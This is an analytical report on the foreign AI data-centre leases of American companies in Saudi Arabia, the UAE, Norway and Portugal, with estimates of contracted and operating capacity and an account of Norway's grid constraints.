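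Amazon's arrangement is the hardest to classify. In May 2025 Humain and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia (Amazon, *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*). Six months later they expanded the plan to as many as 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) refers to the two companies' plans to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips, and Humain's own release says AWS will deploy and manage them. Amazon would therefore run the machines and sell their use to others, which makes it more an operator and investor than a tenant.

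At 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, the AI Zone would need about 300 to 450 MW, more than Together AI's site. But 150,000 chips is an upper limit, and in a 2026 release Humain still referred to the $5 billion as a "joint plan". Amazon says it is also building an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia, which it announced before the AI Zone and expected to open in 2026. That region is Amazon's own site and involves no lease from Humain.

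The expansion that Humain announced in October 2026 is smaller but has firmer dates. EconoTimes, relaying The National's reporting, divides the 84 MW into 14 MW of Nvidia's current Blackwell systems (about 6,000 chips) and 70 MW of the next generation, Vera Rubin (about 21,000 chips). Humain planned to begin installing the Blackwell systems by the end of 2026. Of the Vera Rubin capacity, 50 MW should go to the unnamed American customer by June 2027, and 20 MW to Humain's own cloud service a month or two later. If the chips are split in proportion to power, the American customer would get about 15,000. Both Vera Rubin projects were still subject to final agreements in October, so there may not yet be a binding lease for the 50 MW.

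Humain has other American partners that have rented little or nothing so far. It announced a partnership with Microsoft in August 2026, according to Gizmodo. The next month it agreed to host the models of Reflection AI, an American developer, on its computers in Saudi Arabia. Reflection AI mainly supplies software for now, but the Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reports that the two were also exploring a "compute offtake" deal, meaning a commitment to buy computing capacity.

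Chipmakers' announcements can look like leases because they also state capacity in megawatts. Humain hopes to install 200 MW of Qualcomm equipment from 2026 under a deal between the two companies, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. Someone else still has to rent that equipment. The American private-equity firm Blackstone is involved as an investor. AirTrunk, a data-centre company it owns with a Canadian pension fund, agreed to develop sites with Humain, starting with about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

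### How these deals compare with Humain's plans

Humain wants 6 GW of data centres by 2034. Fortune (2025) reported that it aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by then, which would put it behind only the United States and China. Its interim goal is 3 GW by 2030, according to Nexithon Technologies.

Humain's possible customers with published power figures account for about 1 GW, a third of its 2030 goal, and Amazon would raise that share somewhat. xAI, Together AI, Luma AI and the unnamed American firm make up 900 MW. The Canadian AI developer Cohere adds at least 50 MW, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*, and Nebius may take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. xAI accounts for half of the 1 GW, and its site is among the least documented.

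Adding up Humain's projects is risky because the same capacity may appear in several announcements. At least five of them involve 250 MW:

- Together AI's new data centre
- the next phase of the venture with AMD and Cisco
- the combined size of the Riyadh and Dammam sites by early 2027
- a framework for loans from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund
- a construction contract held by Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor

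Fierce Network treats the first two as separate projects. The others could overlap with them or with each other, since a lease, a loan and a building contract may all be for the same building. The five figures add up to 1.25 GW, but the real total could be as low as 500 MW.

Humain's 6 GW would cost $77 billion, or about $13 million per megawatt, according to Techstrong IT. That estimate probably leaves out most of the chips, since IREN is paying $29 million per megawatt for chips and related equipment alone. Tenants, partners or later loans would have to fund the chips left out.

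Humain has raised only a small part of this sum. In January 2026 it agreed a non-binding framework with the National Infrastructure Fund for up to $1.2 billion. Nexithon Technologies found that the two November loans turned just over half of that into signed agreements, but neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 for its 49% stake. Humain also hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects go ahead despite the risks of war* (2026). It is preparing for a possible stock-market listing but has set no date (Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026)). The signed loans, Aramco's cash and the $2.5 billion Humain hopes to raise would total less than $6 billion, though the Public Investment Fund can add more.

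The National Infrastructure Fund has some protection against paying for grid connections that no tenant uses. Its published rules require that, before financing closes, customers have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or be in advanced negotiations for it. But "advanced negotiations" is a loose standard, and Nexithon Technologies points out that the lender is relying more on Humain's shareholders than on signed leases.

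The Oxagon project is a good reason to treat the long-range targets with caution. In February 2025, the Saudi developer DataVolt agreed to have a 1.5 GW first phase running there by 2028. In September 2026, DataVolt and Humain started work on 100 MW, which they expect to have available in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The planned capacity of the whole campus is now 1.5 GW.

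### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The Emirati plan is more concentrated. On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). After Iran's attacks, officials began to redesign it as a network of sites across the country.

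Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. Its landlord is G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's subsidiary Khazna, which S&P Global (2025) calls the country's largest wholesale data-centre provider, is developing the site. Wholesale providers rent out space and power in large blocks, usually to a few big customers. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. Nvidia makes the chips, and Cisco's main business is the equipment that connects them.

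SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is the partner whose contribution is least clear. It is part of the original Stargate, a joint venture with OpenAI and Oracle that builds data centres in the United States. The Abu Dhabi project shares the Stargate name, but an Emirati company is building it.

Stargate UAE will cost about $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The research group Epoch AI estimated $37.9 billion. Both figures must include the chips, since each comes to at least $30 million per megawatt. The partners have not published a rent or a contract length, so it is unclear whether OpenAI must pay for the full 1 GW or only for what it uses.

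Computing resources on the campus are "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region (UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*).

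Emiratis can still use the campus. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can buy services from Oracle or OpenAI without renting any machines. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that this figure counts people within reach, that it came without a method, and that G42's announcement of the project named no overseas customers. One gigawatt looks like far more than the Emirates need, even though their government wants AI agents working in half of its services within two years. Judged by size, Stargate UAE therefore resembles a lease for power, but its operators also have a large local customer in the Emirati state.

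The first 200 MW is close to operating. In October 2025, G42 promised to deliver it during 2026 and the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). By December, the company expected to complete the first phase in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images, had seen two partly built structures in November 2025 and no clear sign of others. It forecast that both would be operational in December 2026.

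Khazna announced in early December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*), about a quarter later than G42 had planned. That is a modest delay for a project of this size in a year of war. The site is now in commissioning, the testing stage, so the full 200 MW is not yet operating. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) gives a larger figure because it includes a separate 100 MW site in Ajman, another emirate, which Khazna is preparing to hand over.

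The remaining 800 MW will take much longer. Contractors are only now mobilising for the next phase. The first two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so if Khazna started eight more of the same size at once, it could finish them around the middle of 2028, just ahead of G42's target of October 2028. Epoch AI estimated January 2028, but it assumed that work on those buildings would begin much earlier, so its estimate now looks too optimistic.

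### The bargain with Washington

The Gulf states wanted American chips, and the US government could withhold them. In May 2025, the US government announced agreements that would bring hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, including types that earlier administrations had restricted (*Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*). Washington still had to approve the exports. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* relays an Emirati statement, made a year after the campus announcement, that the first batch of approved chips had arrived.

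In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. The promise about China mattered because of G42's past links with Chinese firms. The UAE also promised to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to people Washington has not approved, and to work with American officials to check who uses the computers.

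Saudi Arabia's side of the bargain was part of a $600 billion investment and trade package that it signed with the Trump administration in May 2025. Gizmodo reports that the package included $20 billion for new data centres in the United States, alongside Saudi purchases of American weapons. In November 2025 Humain announced a partnership with the American company Global AI to build large data centres in the United States and elsewhere. The same month it set out a three-year plan to divide up to 600,000 Nvidia chips between Saudi Arabia and the United States, so the kingdom itself would receive fewer than that.

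Each side therefore got something it could not easily get alone. The Gulf states received chips, well-known tenants and American companies to run the machines. The United States received pledges of investment, a large market for its technology and a say in who uses the chips. The Gulf's gains are easier to check because buildings and chip deliveries are visible, whereas an investment pledge spread over several years can include money that the investor would have spent in America anyway.

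Both governments also hope to sell compute abroad, much as they sell oil. Foreign customers would send their work over fibre-optic cables and pay for the results, so the host country could earn money from its gas and sunlight without shipping fuel. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) describes DataVolt's plans to do this from the Red Sea coast. Together AI's and Cohere's agreements fit the same strategy.

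The comparison with oil has limits, because most of the cost of compute goes to imports. Humain will spend far more on chips than on electricity, and much of that money goes to American chipmakers before Humain makes any profit.

Amin has nevertheless said that an AI data centre costs about 30% less to build and run in Saudi Arabia than anywhere else, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's new models with Groq* (2025). That is hard to believe, because Humain pays about as much for chips as anyone else and would have to avoid nearly all of its other costs to save 30%. Cheap loans from the Saudi state could lower the price tenants pay, but Saudi Arabia would then be subsidising the compute it exports.

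## What have American firms rented in northern Europe and elsewhere?

Microsoft has leased about 95,000 AI chips from Nscale at two European sites, Narvik in northern Norway and Sines in Portugal. Based on the power per chip in Nscale's other plans, these chips would need roughly 235 MW, about an eighth of the capacity that American firms plan to use in the Gulf. However, Microsoft has signed contracts for all of this capacity, while several of the Gulf projects have no published contract. OpenAI also planned to rent from Nscale in Norway and Britain, but in April 2026 it dropped the Norwegian plan and paused the British one.

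| Site | American tenant | Size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, first contract | Microsoft | About 52,000 chips | Contracted September 2025, buildings under construction |
| Narvik, expansion | Microsoft | Over 30,000 chips | Contracted April 2026, due in 2027 |
| Narvik, Stargate Norway | OpenAI | About half of 230 MW | Talks ended without a lease |
| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | 12,600 chips | Contracted October 2025, deliveries planned from early 2026 |
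| Loughton, England | Microsoft | 23,040 chips, 50 MW | Microsoft withdrew by October 2026 |
| Stargate UK | OpenAI | Up to 8,000 chips at first | Paused April 2026 |

### How Microsoft took over Narvik

The Narvik campus began as an OpenAI project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, from July 2025, describes a 230 MW site that might later grow by 290 MW, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. It lists plentiful hydropower, cheap energy, a cool climate and an established industrial base as the reasons for choosing Narvik. OpenAI said only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or buyer, which is a much weaker commitment than a lease. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* puts OpenAI's intended share at about half the capacity.

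Microsoft signed first, in September 2025. Its $6.2 billion contract covers 52,000 chips, according to the research firm Sacra. If each draws as much power as the chips Nscale planned for Loughton, together they need about 114 MW, so Microsoft and OpenAI would have had roughly half the campus each.

The contract works out at about $2.70 per chip-hour over five years. Microsoft would pay close to $11 million per megawatt each year, slightly more than it pays IREN in Texas. The comparison is rough because the two contracts may count megawatts differently, but it doesn't suggest that Microsoft got a discount for Norway's cheap electricity.

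In September 2025 Aker agreed to put $285 million in cash and the land for the data centre into Nscale in return for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Aker gave up its half of the joint venture the following March, leaving Nscale in sole charge of the site.

The day after Nscale announced Microsoft's expansion in April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks about the campus but never reached an agreement. If each chip needs 3.1 kilowatts, the figure from Nscale's plan for the same generation of chips in West Virginia, the 30,000 extra chips would need about 93 MW. Microsoft would then use around 90% of the campus's 230 MW, leaving little room for a second large tenant.

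Nscale gave no price for the expansion. EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that Microsoft's contracts with Nscale, including one for the much larger site in Texas, together allow for payments of up to about $43.8 billion through December 2033.

Construction is behind the original schedule. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the first Narvik data centre would be ready in 2027, so the target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 could no longer be met. In September, the Norwegian builder Hent, which already had a contract for a 25 MW building, signed a contract for two more with a combined capacity of 75 MW. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that work had started and should finish in 2027.

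Those three buildings supply 100 MW, which is less than half of the campus and probably enough only for Microsoft's first contract. The rest needs more buildings and perhaps more money. In May, Nscale's lenders left funding uncommitted for a further 115 MW, exactly half of 230 MW. If that is the second half of the existing plan, Microsoft's expansion was still not fully financed a month after Nscale announced it.

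In July, Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional power company, set up a jointly owned company to manage the site's facilities, according to Nscale (2026). Microsoft will therefore rely on Nscale, a British company, for the chips it rents and on a partly Norwegian operator for the buildings that house them.

### Will OpenAI use Narvik through Microsoft?

OpenAI may still use the Narvik chips through Microsoft. Techzine, citing an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to CNBC, wrote that OpenAI would now lease the capacity from Microsoft. The news site Parameter wrote that the two companies were still discussing the plan. Neither account mentions a signed agreement, so Parameter's more cautious version is safer. Fenstad still named OpenAI as a Narvik customer in September, but that probably reflects the original announcement.

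The plan suits OpenAI because it has already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Renting the Norwegian chips through Azure would count towards that sum, while a lease from Nscale would have been an additional obligation. The spokesperson said that renting through Azure "makes more financial sense".

It would also move risk from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft must pay Nscale for five years whatever OpenAI does, so if OpenAI took the chips for a shorter period, Microsoft would have to find other users for them. Microsoft could do this more easily than most tenants because it can offer the chips to any Azure customer. In Nscale's announcement, Microsoft's Jon Tinter said the campus would serve growing demand from customers across Europe and did not mention OpenAI.

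Narvik's size and remoteness suggest that it was leased for its electricity supply, but Tinter describes it as a regional site for European customers, some of whom may need their data to stay in Europe.

### Britain and Portugal

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a small project built around local customers, with Nscale and Nvidia in September 2025. Nscale said it would deploy OpenAI's technology in Britain with a particular focus on "sovereign workloads", meaning jobs that customers want or need to keep inside the country. The plan was for up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, according to Quartz (2026). At Loughton's power per chip, that would be about 17 MW rising to 67 MW.

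In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing high energy costs and the country's regulatory environment. According to Particle.news' *Microsoft Takes Over Norway Stargate Site as OpenAI Reworks Europe Strategy*, the regulatory problem was uncertainty over training data, the text and other material used to build AI models.

The complaint about energy is believable. At three times the American price, a megawatt of power would cost about $2 million a year, a fifth of the rent Microsoft pays IREN per megawatt.

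Training-data rules are a weaker explanation, because Stargate UK was mainly meant to run finished models for British customers. Both problems also existed when OpenAI announced the project seven months earlier, but its budget had since changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that OpenAI's infrastructure plans had fallen from $1.4 trillion to a forecast of $600 billion. A company cutting that much would probably start with its most expensive locations. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* notes that the British and Norwegian news came only a week apart.

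The Decoder also cites a Bloomberg report that Google is taking Nscale's data centre in London. If the report is correct, at least one large American company was willing to pay British prices in the same month that OpenAI complained about them.

Microsoft left Loughton because of the wait for electricity, but Britain's grid can't fully explain its retreat from Nscale, because Microsoft had already dropped its plans for Monarch in West Virginia. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) cites a November Financial Times report that Microsoft had also turned down an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas. Sacra puts that option at 700 MW. Narvik is the only site where Microsoft took more capacity in 2026.

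The Portuguese lease is smaller and has attracted less attention. In October 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent 12,600 chips, which would draw about 27 MW, in Start Campus's building at Sines, a port south of Lisbon. *Nscale inks massive AI infrastructure deal with Microsoft* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the start of deliveries, a year or more ahead of Loughton. Start Campus already had a site, which helps explain the early date.

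Nscale also has a second Norwegian project, at Glomfjord, but it is developing that one for the Chinese company ByteDance.

### How much spare power does northern Norway have?

Northern Norway currently forms one of the country's several electricity price areas. The region's rivers produce a lot of hydropower for a small population, and the lines out of the region can carry only part of the surplus to bigger markets. As a result, wholesale prices there have usually been among the lowest in Europe in recent years.

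Narvik's low electricity prices probably mattered less in 2025 than the large amount of power it had available soon. Even free electricity for the roughly 114 MW in Microsoft's first contract would save only about $75 million a year compared with the American price, or 6% of the annual rent.

That advantage is shrinking quickly. By May 2026, Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's high-voltage grid, had stopped reserving capacity for new large users north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle. The area includes Narvik. Statnett's *Svarbrev* (2026), a letter to the energy regulator, explains that the company had already reserved about 1,150 MW there for new users and could not safely promise more. That is five times the capacity of the whole Narvik campus.

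Reports that Norway limits new data centres to 5 MW stem from a hold on new reservations of grid capacity above 5 MW in one region. The hold also applies to factories and hydrogen plants. Customers with existing reservations keep them. Statnett expects some of these reservations to fall through, particularly those for hydrogen and ammonia projects, but it did not offer their places to the next customers in the queue.

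The letter also shows that the surplus is less convenient for Narvik than OpenAI's announcement implied. The nearest areas with spare power are Svartisen and Helgeland, to the south. Statnett has reserved about 1,000 MW for new users in Helgeland, and the surplus there will disappear even if only some of them build. A new line to Sweden would allow about 700 MW of extra demand. Nscale alone has asked for up to 1 GW at Hemnes in Helgeland, where Valle describes the queue as already packed.

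Customers who get connected may have to accept interruptions. Statnett expects to attach conditions to many connections, and it is working on systems that would automatically cut off some newly connected customers after a fault. In a companion letter, Statnett (2026) warned that strong growth in demand could force it to reduce consumption temporarily when there is little wind. A training run can save its progress and restart, but a customer-facing service needs a backup elsewhere. Interruptions would therefore make Narvik less suitable for the European customers that Tinter described.

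Statnett is also studying whether to split northern Norway into two price areas. If the boundary fell near Svartisen, Narvik would be in the northern area, where prices would probably rise whenever power was short. Microsoft and Nscale's contract determines which of them would pay the increase, but the companies have not published its electricity terms.

### Norway's pause on new data centres

Norwegian policy on data centres changed sharply within a few months. In March 2026 the government and Statnett told Argus that they remained committed to "technology-neutral" connections, under which a data centre would compete for capacity on the same terms as a smelter (*Nordic data centres to support power demand growth*, 2026). In August the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, still rejected a special licence for data centres, saying it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment (Tu.no, *Danmark,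 Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026). Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, took over in September and announced plans for such a licence on 9 November.

The figures that Statnett supplied help to explain the change. Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, lists them:

| Data-centre demand in Norway | Capacity |
|---|---|
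| Connected and operating | 800 MW |
| Reserved, awaiting construction | 4,200 MW |
| Formal applications in the queue | 9,100 MW |
| Informal enquiries | 18,000 MW |
| Highest electricity demand of the whole country, for comparison | Just over 25,000 MW |

The last two categories of data-centre demand surely contain many projects that nobody will build, as similar queues in Texas do. The reservations are more serious, but some of them also look speculative. If data centres used all 4,200 MW of reserved capacity around the clock, they would consume about 37 TWh a year. Statnett forecasts, according to Argus, that data centres in the entire Nordic region will use 28 TWh in 2030, up from 8 TWh in 2024. Statnett therefore seems to expect that many of the reserved projects will shrink, start late or never open.

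Statnett has stopped granting data centres new grid reservations anywhere in Norway until 1 August 2027 at the latest. According to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026), it has also paused applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid and new requests for technical approval of data-centre equipment. These additional pauses may affect developers who thought their place was safe. Sævold (2026) found in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only 6 of 24 reservations due by 1 August could proceed as normal.

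The pause threatens Nscale's next plans more than Narvik's first buildings, which are already under construction. The extra 290 MW in the original Narvik plan falls under both the northern hold and the national pause unless Nscale already has a reservation for it. According to Fenstad, the 1 GW application for Hemnes and another application for 140 MW were still in the queue in September.

Norway's government wants to give priority to data centres that benefit society, but it has yet to define them. Micaelsen said that most people would include a centre that keeps health data or the tax system running, and would exclude one that mines cryptocurrency. An AI campus rented to Microsoft falls in between, because it could serve Norwegian hospitals, train a model for sale worldwide, or do both. The government plans to present its definition in autumn 2027, so a company considering a new Norwegian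 lease can't yet know whether its project would qualify.

Norwegian law requires grid operators to connect customers who ask, although operators can make large users wait and charge them for the necessary works. Statnett told the regulator that queues will be "the new normal". It says it may seek an exemption from the duty to connect if studies show that connecting the whole northern queue would cost society more than it is worth.

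Denmark reached the same point earlier. Its grid operator, Energinet, paused new connections on 2 March 2026, initially for three months, according to doi.dk's *Energinets pauses new connections to the electricity grid* (2026). It had received requests for 60 GW, of which data centres accounted for 14 GW, or less than a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*. According to a Danish Energy Agency note, *Mulighed for midlertidigt at sætte nettilslutninger i bero*, a pause would be meant to give an overview and allow agreement on objective criteria for who is connected first. Denmark has since put a definition of a socially useful data centre into law, and Tveitdal reports that Norway may copy the approach.

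### Exporting compute or exporting electricity

The dispute over the grid reflects an argument about how Norway should use its hydropower. The country can send the electricity abroad by cable, sell it to industry at home, or use it to run computers and export the results. Supporters of data centres say computing keeps more of the value in the country. When Hent won its contract at Narvik, Jan Jahren, who runs its parent company Sentia, said the project would bring jobs, skills and orders for local suppliers. Although Micaelsen is restricting data centres, he also argues that they can make Norway more digitally independent.

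Critics reply that the centres have created fewer jobs than promised for the amount of power they use. *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) also describes complaints that developers have levelled hilltops and built near scenic fjords, and that some subcontractors have broken Norwegian labour law. Energy officials warned in the autumn that continued growth could leave Norway short of power within a few years and push up household bills. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, said that supplying every proposed data centre was no longer "desirable or possible".

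The figures for Narvik partly support both sides. Running all 230 MW for a year would use about 2 TWh. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power companies would earn around $100 million, and they would earn about the same from any other buyer at that price. Microsoft's rent is worth more than ten times as much, but most of it will leave Norway to buy American chips and pay foreign lenders and a British landlord. Residents gain mainly from wages, local taxes, building work and whatever Aker earns on its shares.

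The case for a data centre is strongest where the power has no other good use. This was mostly true of Narvik in 2025, when northern Norway had a surplus that its lines could not carry away, and a data centre could earn income from cheap electricity while taking little from anyone else. Most of that surplus is now promised to new customers, so each further data centre competes with other industry and raises the price for everyone in the area. Public bodies own most of Norway's hydropower, so residents would get some of that money back through state and municipal budgets, but households would have to pay the higher bills first.

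One of the government's ideas is to make developers help pay for new power production. This would partly answer the objection about bills, since new data centres would bring some of their own supply. It would also make renting in Norway slower and more expensive for the next tenant, whereas Microsoft could rent at Narvik without waiting for new power production to be built.

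## How much capacity have foreign leases delivered?

Foreign leases have delivered very little computing capacity so far. American tenants have announced about 2.1 GW abroad, but only about 235 MW of that is under a confirmed binding contract, and probably less than 100 MW was running in December 2026. By comparison, one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic already has more than 1 GW.

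All figures in the table are in megawatts. A range that starts at zero means the companies have not published enough information to determine the figure.

| Tenant and location | Announced | Under binding contract | Operating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abu Dhabi | 1,000 | 0–1,000 | 0 (200 in commissioning) |
| xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 | 0–500 | 0–40 |
| Together AI, Saudi Arabia | 250 | 0–250 | 0–15 |
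| Luma AI, Saudi Arabia | 100 | 0–100 | Unknown, probably small |
| Unnamed American customer, Saudi Arabia | 50 | 0 in October | 0 |
| Microsoft, Narvik, first contract | 114 | 114 | 0 |
| Microsoft, Narvik, expansion | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| Microsoft, Sines | 27 | 27 | 0–27 |
| **Total** | **About 2,130** | **About 235–2,080** | **0–80, plus Luma AI's share** |

Microsoft holds all the capacity that is certainly under contract. The upper figure of 2,080 MW is probably far too high, because it assumes that every Gulf lease except the unnamed customer's is binding. Khazna would be less likely to build 200 MW in Abu Dhabi without some commitment from OpenAI or Oracle, and Together AI and Humain have set delivery dates. If those two commitments are binding, the contracted total is closer to 700 MW.

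The operating figures are the least certain, because companies rarely announce when a batch of chips starts running. Microsoft's chips at Sines were due from early 2026 and Together AI's first 7,000 by November. Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure* puts xAI's first Saudi installation at about 18,000 chips, or roughly 40 MW. The total of 80 MW assumes all three have arrived in full.

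This column will soon change when the Abu Dhabi site is commissioned, though probably not until 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a December start, but that projection is based on a satellite image more than a year old, and Khazna has only just begun testing.

The table leaves out Amazon's project in Riyadh, where Amazon is more an operator than a tenant. At 300 to 450 MW, the project would be one of the larger entries. The table also leaves out the ordinary cloud space that hyperscalers rent in many foreign cities, often without announcing it.

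The contracted total omits two newer projects tied to Anthropic because their capacity is harder to establish. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) lists Norway and Canada as the only places where Anthropic has disclosed commitments to renewable power. The Norwegian project involves a $4.7 billion lease with Bitdeer, a bitcoin-mining company, and the Canadian project involves a planned campus at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia. At the price Microsoft pays in Narvik, $4.7 billion would rent about 85 MW of installed chips for five years, or much more capacity if Anthropic brought its own chips. The Norwegian lease alone could therefore raise the contracted total by a third or more.

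### Counting rules

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by IT power, which excludes cooling. It estimates a site's total power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

Gizmodo describes Together AI's 250 MW as electricity. If that is the supply to the whole site, the computers get 180 to 210 MW. Epoch AI treats Stargate UAE's 1 GW as IT power, so adding the two figures may mix different measures. If every figure in the table except Stargate UAE's covers the whole site, the announced total of 2.1 GW amounts to about 1.8 GW of IT power.

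A campus's total capacity is also much larger than a tenant's share. Counting all 5 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus as OpenAI's overstates the company's planned capacity fivefold and the capacity of the finished buildings 25-fold.

Capacity that one American firm resells to another is counted once, so the total stays the same if OpenAI rents the Narvik chips through Microsoft. OpenAI and Oracle share an entry to avoid double counting, because they have not published how they will divide the Abu Dhabi cluster. Humain's unnamed customer could be a company already in the table, in which case the customer's 50 MW may be part of a larger plan.

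Microsoft's figures are estimates from chip counts. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. That is 1.9 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.2 in Nscale's plan for Loughton. Using the lower figure for Sines and the first Narvik contract would reduce Microsoft's total to about 220 MW.

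### Comparison with domestic projects

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. By November, Epoch AI ranked the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, third, with 824 MW. Together the three sites have about 2.8 GW running, a third more than the total capacity American tenants have announced in the foreign leases in the table. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if all three estimates were too high by that factor, the sites would have at least twenty times the capacity now running under the foreign leases.

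OpenAI's largest domestic lease is bigger still. In August, the company signed a 20-year lease for an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own and operate. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure will support the campus. If the campus uses all that power, its computers will get roughly 7 to 8 GW, three to four times the foreign total.

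None of the Ohio campus is running yet. The first 800 MW is due in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. G42 aims to finish Stargate UAE in October 2028, so for a time OpenAI could have about as much capacity available in Abu Dhabi as in Ohio.

The Ohio lease also shows that domestic landlords can find powerful backers. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of data-centre capacity. It could pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, according to press reports that Deutscher cites. Such support helps a landlord in much the same way as the Saudi state's backing helps Humain.

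Plans for on-site power are even larger. Better Data Center Project found 177 GW of planned gas generating capacity dedicated to American data centres. Developers will probably never build much of it because the wait for turbines is so long. But even 5% would be nearly 9 GW of generating capacity, about four times the announced foreign leases.

Anthropic has shortened its wait for generators by taking over another company's orders. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, relays a Financial Times report that in September Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texan power supplier. OnePWR had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but lacked the money to complete the purchase. With no generators kept in reserve, 1.7 GW could run about 1.2 to 1.4 GW of computers, five or six times what Microsoft has contracted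 at Narvik and Sines. The $3.4 billion price works out at $2 million per megawatt, a small fraction of what the chips would cost. It is not known where Anthropic will use the generators.

ServerNews' *В I полугодии 2026 года ЦОД в Северной Америке* (2026) reports, citing the property company JLL, that customers took up a record 25 GW of data-centre capacity in North America in the first half of 2026. Much of that is probably still under construction. At that pace, North American customers take up as much capacity in about two weeks as American tenants have announced in all these foreign leases.

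### How much of the world's AI compute is in the United States?

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10% has gone to China, including chips made there, which leaves about 18% for every other country.

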